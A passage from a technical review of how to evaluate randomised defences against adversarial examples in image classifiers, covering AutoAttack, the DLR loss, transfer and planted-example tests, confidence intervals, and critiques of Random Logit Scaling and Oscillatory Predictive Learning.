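$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y)=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}}.$$

Here $z_y$ is the logit of the correct class, and $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. If a designer multiplies all the logits by 100, the factor cancels, which it does not do in cross-entropy. On one CIFAR-10 network, the cross-entropy gradient was zero for almost every pixel value until Croce and Hein scaled the logits down. The Carlini-Wagner loss is less prone to this problem, but attacks using it left accuracy up to 21 points higher than attacks using DLR on some deterministic networks, and never more than 5 points lower.

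The standard version of AutoAttack combines APGD on the cross-entropy loss, APGD on a targeted form of the DLR loss, the minimum-distortion attack FAB, and the Square attack. It needs no tuning, and it counts an image as broken if any of the four succeeds.

Croce and Hein adapted AutoAttack for randomised defences. APGD averages 20 gradients at each step and uses the untargeted losses. Square accepts a change only if it improves the average loss over 20 passes, and runs for 1,000 iterations instead of 5,000. They dropped FAB because it returns images on or very near the decision boundary, where a small variation in the network can undo the error. The Carlini-Wagner attack has the same weakness at $\kappa=0$.

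Their results with an energy-based defence fit that explanation. With a budget of 4/255, the least random version was 83% accurate under FAB and 43% accurate under APGD on cross-entropy. But randomness had so little effect on this version that something else may also have hampered FAB.

In all nine tests of randomised defences, accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the designers had reported, by more than ten points in seven of them. The accuracy of one version of the energy-based defence fell from 47.6% to 9.9% at 8/255. We can therefore learn little about how robust this type of defence is from Lucas and colleagues' finding that it does equally well with fixed noise.

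Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test. Its twenty draws may be too few, and it can't correct wrong gradients inside a defence. Its way of combining attacks can also exaggerate their success. For each image, Croce and Hein take the attack that does best on average over five runs. Suppose two attacks each fool the defence on half of all draws. If the evaluator picks the better one for each image and scores it on the same five runs, the expected accuracy is about 38% instead of 50%. Scoring the selected attack on new draws avoids this.

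*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) automates the choice of attacks, using AutoAttack's components. This saves manual work, but choosing among attacks cannot correct a fault they all share.

### Try attacks that don't use the defence's gradients

Gradient-free and transfer attacks can expose misleading gradients, as Square did for weight-covariance alignment. A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one, because randomness hampers these attacks too. Square compares the network's outputs for two very similar images, and the defence's noise can easily exceed the difference between those outputs. The evaluator should therefore also run Square on the deterministic version of the defence. Lucas and colleagues suggest that if Square does much better on that version, randomness may have been hiding a weakness.

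Good source networks for a transfer attack include the same network without noise, a separately trained copy and an undefended network. The adversarial examples should have a high margin on the source network or use the whole perturbation budget. The attack code should also be checked for what it returns when the attack fails. According to *Indicators of Attack Failure*, AutoAttack returns the original image when it finds no adversarial example, so the target is never tested on the perturbed image, which might have fooled it.

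### Plant an example and see whether the attack finds it

A failed attack can mean that the defence is robust or that the attack is weak. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, separate the two by building a network that certainly has an adversarial example:

1. Sample random points well inside the budget around a test image, and others exactly at its edge.
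2. Pass them all through the defended network, up to its last layer.
3. Train a new last layer to tell the inner points from the edge points, and scale its weights so that the logits keep their original range. Skip the image if the layer can't separate them perfectly.
4. Run the original attack on this modified network, starting from the unperturbed image. Every edge point is now a known adversarial example, so an attack that finds nothing is too weak.
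5. Try about as many random points as the attack made queries. If random search also succeeds, the test was too easy.

The original evaluations of 11 of 13 published defences failed this test. Other researchers had already broken nine of the 11, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two with stronger attacks. A defence may still be strong if its evaluation fails the test, but that evaluation is no longer evidence of its strength.

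If the defence includes a detector, the planted example must also evade it. Zimmermann and colleagues add an inverted test, in which the attack must find an example that the detector rejects. An attack that ignores the detector might pass one of these tests by luck, but is unlikely to pass both.

A randomised defence's features vary between draws, so a layer trained on one draw may fail to separate the points on the next. The evaluator has to train the layer on many draws and confirm that the planted examples still work on new draws. Otherwise the attack could fail because there is no working adversarial example to find.

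*Indicators of Attack Failure* instead monitors the attack while it runs and distinguishes problems in the loss surface, such as obfuscated gradients, from mistakes in the optimisation. Either method can also catch errors in an evaluator's own code. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* warns that adaptive evaluations contain bugs too, as Carlini's reimplementation of activation pruning did.

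### Score on fresh draws, with an interval

Once the attack has finished, the evaluator classifies each example on draws that neither built nor selected it. Suppose the defence labels 55% of 1,000 attacked images correctly, with one draw each. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.55\times0.45}{1000}}\approx0.0157,$$

and 1.96 times this gives a 95% interval of about 3 points either way, from 52% to 58%.

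More draws per image narrow only part of this interval. With $n$ images and $k$ draws per image, the variance of the measured accuracy is

$$\frac1n\left(\operatorname{Var}(p)+\frac{\mathbb E[p(1-p)]}{k}\right),$$

where $p$ is the chance of a correct answer and varies from image to image. Extra draws shrink the second term, but not the differences between images. Suppose 40% of the images are always right, 30% are always wrong and 30% are right half the time, which again averages 55%.

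| Images | Draws per image | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 3.1 points |
| 1,000 | 10 | 2.6 points |
| 1,000 | 100 | 2.6 points |
| 4,000 | 1 | 1.5 points |

Ten random draws slightly reduce the margin of error for accuracy on images beyond the test set, and 100 draws reduce it hardly any further. If the estimate covers only these 1,000 images, the draws are the only source of random error, and using ten reduces the margin from 1.7 points to 0.5.

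A claim about repeated attempts requires more draws. To measure accuracy over 20 tries, the evaluator has to classify each example at least 20 times. But more images or draws at this stage cannot correct for a weak attack. The interval describes accuracy under the attack that was run, and a better attack may reduce accuracy far below it.

### Random Logit Scaling

*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) defends against attackers who see only a model's scores. It multiplies all the logits by one random positive number before returning them. This preserves the order of the classes, so the model loses no accuracy. An input gets the same label on every draw, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating it, and an adversarial example on the decision boundary works as reliably as one far beyond it.

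The attacker had 10,000 queries per image and a perturbation budget of 0.05. With random factors between 0.5 and 1,000, the Square attack's success rate on a CIFAR-10 network fell from 100% to 43%. Four other attacks also did worse.

Dashtbani and colleagues say openly that the defence doesn't stop attacks that use only the label. They leave these out partly because such attacks take thousands of queries. But a service that returns scores also reveals the label, and their attacker can make 10,000 queries, so a label-only attack would be a fair test.

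Dashtbani and colleagues tested an attacker who averages several answers for each image. With the same range of factors, Square succeeded 42.5% of the time with ten answers and 73.2% with 100, although on different sets of images. The main results stop at ten answers, and the result for 100 is in an appendix. They accept that enough repeated queries could remove the effect of the randomness, but point to the number of queries this would take.

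A scale-free loss might avoid that cost. If the random factor is $m$, the attacker receives $mz_i$ instead of $z_i$, and

$$-\frac{mz_y-m\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{mz_{\pi_1}-mz_{\pi_3}}=\mathrm{DLR}(x,y).$$

A single query therefore gives the same DLR value as the undefended model. Averaging takes far more queries. The factor's standard deviation is 58% of its mean, so if two images differ by 1% in their margins, the attacker needs about 6,700 queries for each before the noise is as small as the difference. Dashtbani and colleagues didn't test a scale-free loss, and only an experiment can show how well Square works with one. Using DLR requires the service to return logits, as in their threat model. If it returned probabilities instead, large factors would make most of them round to 0 or 1.

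Dashtbani and colleagues also argue that their defence's robustness is genuine because doubling the queries from 5,000 to 10,000 raised Square's success by only about two points. Their own results for a competing defence, AAA, weaken this argument. AAA distorts the scores in a fixed pattern, and the same doubling raised Square's success against it only from 44.5% to 46.2%, but an attack they designed for AAA succeeded 81% of the time. They tested their own defence only with averaging, a general-purpose method.

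### Oscillatory Predictive Learning

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* tests a very different defence, Oscillatory Predictive Learning. Its units start in random states and, over several steps, pull one another towards agreement like coupled oscillators. The network first learns to predict one altered view of an image from another, then learns to classify. It never trains on adversarial examples. The table gives its CIFAR-10 accuracy for perturbation budgets of 8/255 in $L_\infty$ and 0.5 in $L_2$.

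| Attack | $L_\infty$ | $L_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.8% | 86.8% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 5 draws per step | 76.1% | 82.1% |
| AutoAttack, randomised version, 20 draws | 76.6% | – |
| Square | 81.8% | – |
| PGD examples transferred from a ResNet-50 | 70.6% | 78.5% |

This is a broader evaluation than most. Increasing PGD from 10 to 100 steps lowered $L_\infty$ accuracy from 79.8% to 76.1%, with most of the drop in the first 50 steps. The paper also reports that Square was less effective than the gradient attacks, as expected when gradients are informative.

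Transfer attacks, however, beat the best direct attack by more than five points in $L_\infty$ and three in $L_2$, even though their examples were built on an ordinary network without any access to the defence. This is one of Athalye and colleagues' warning signs of gradient obfuscation. The paper acknowledges the $L_\infty$ result but keeps 76.6% as its headline figure, although its own evidence shows that robust accuracy is at most 70.6%. The stated uncertainty of 0.76 points is the standard deviation over five trained networks, so it doesn't cover weaknesses in the attack.

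The randomness probably isn't the main obstacle, because a network with fixed starting states scored 76.8% in a separate run with slightly different training settings. That network deserves much closer attention. It is deterministic, so the evaluator could attack it with the full AutoAttack, including FAB and the targeted DLR attack, which the paper's protocol for randomised defences omits. The evaluator could then score the resulting examples on the random version.

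Three other tests are missing: a sweep over the number of draws, a planted adversarial example, and transfer from a more similar network. A good source for the transfer test is the paper's own version of the defence in which the oscillators move in four dimensions instead of two. That version has higher accuracy without an attack (92.1%), but its accuracy under attack falls to 0.03%. Because it is so similar to the defence, adversarial examples built on it might transfer better than those built on a ResNet-50. If the defence kept about 70% accuracy in all these tests, it would match the best adversarially trained network in Lee and Kim's tests.
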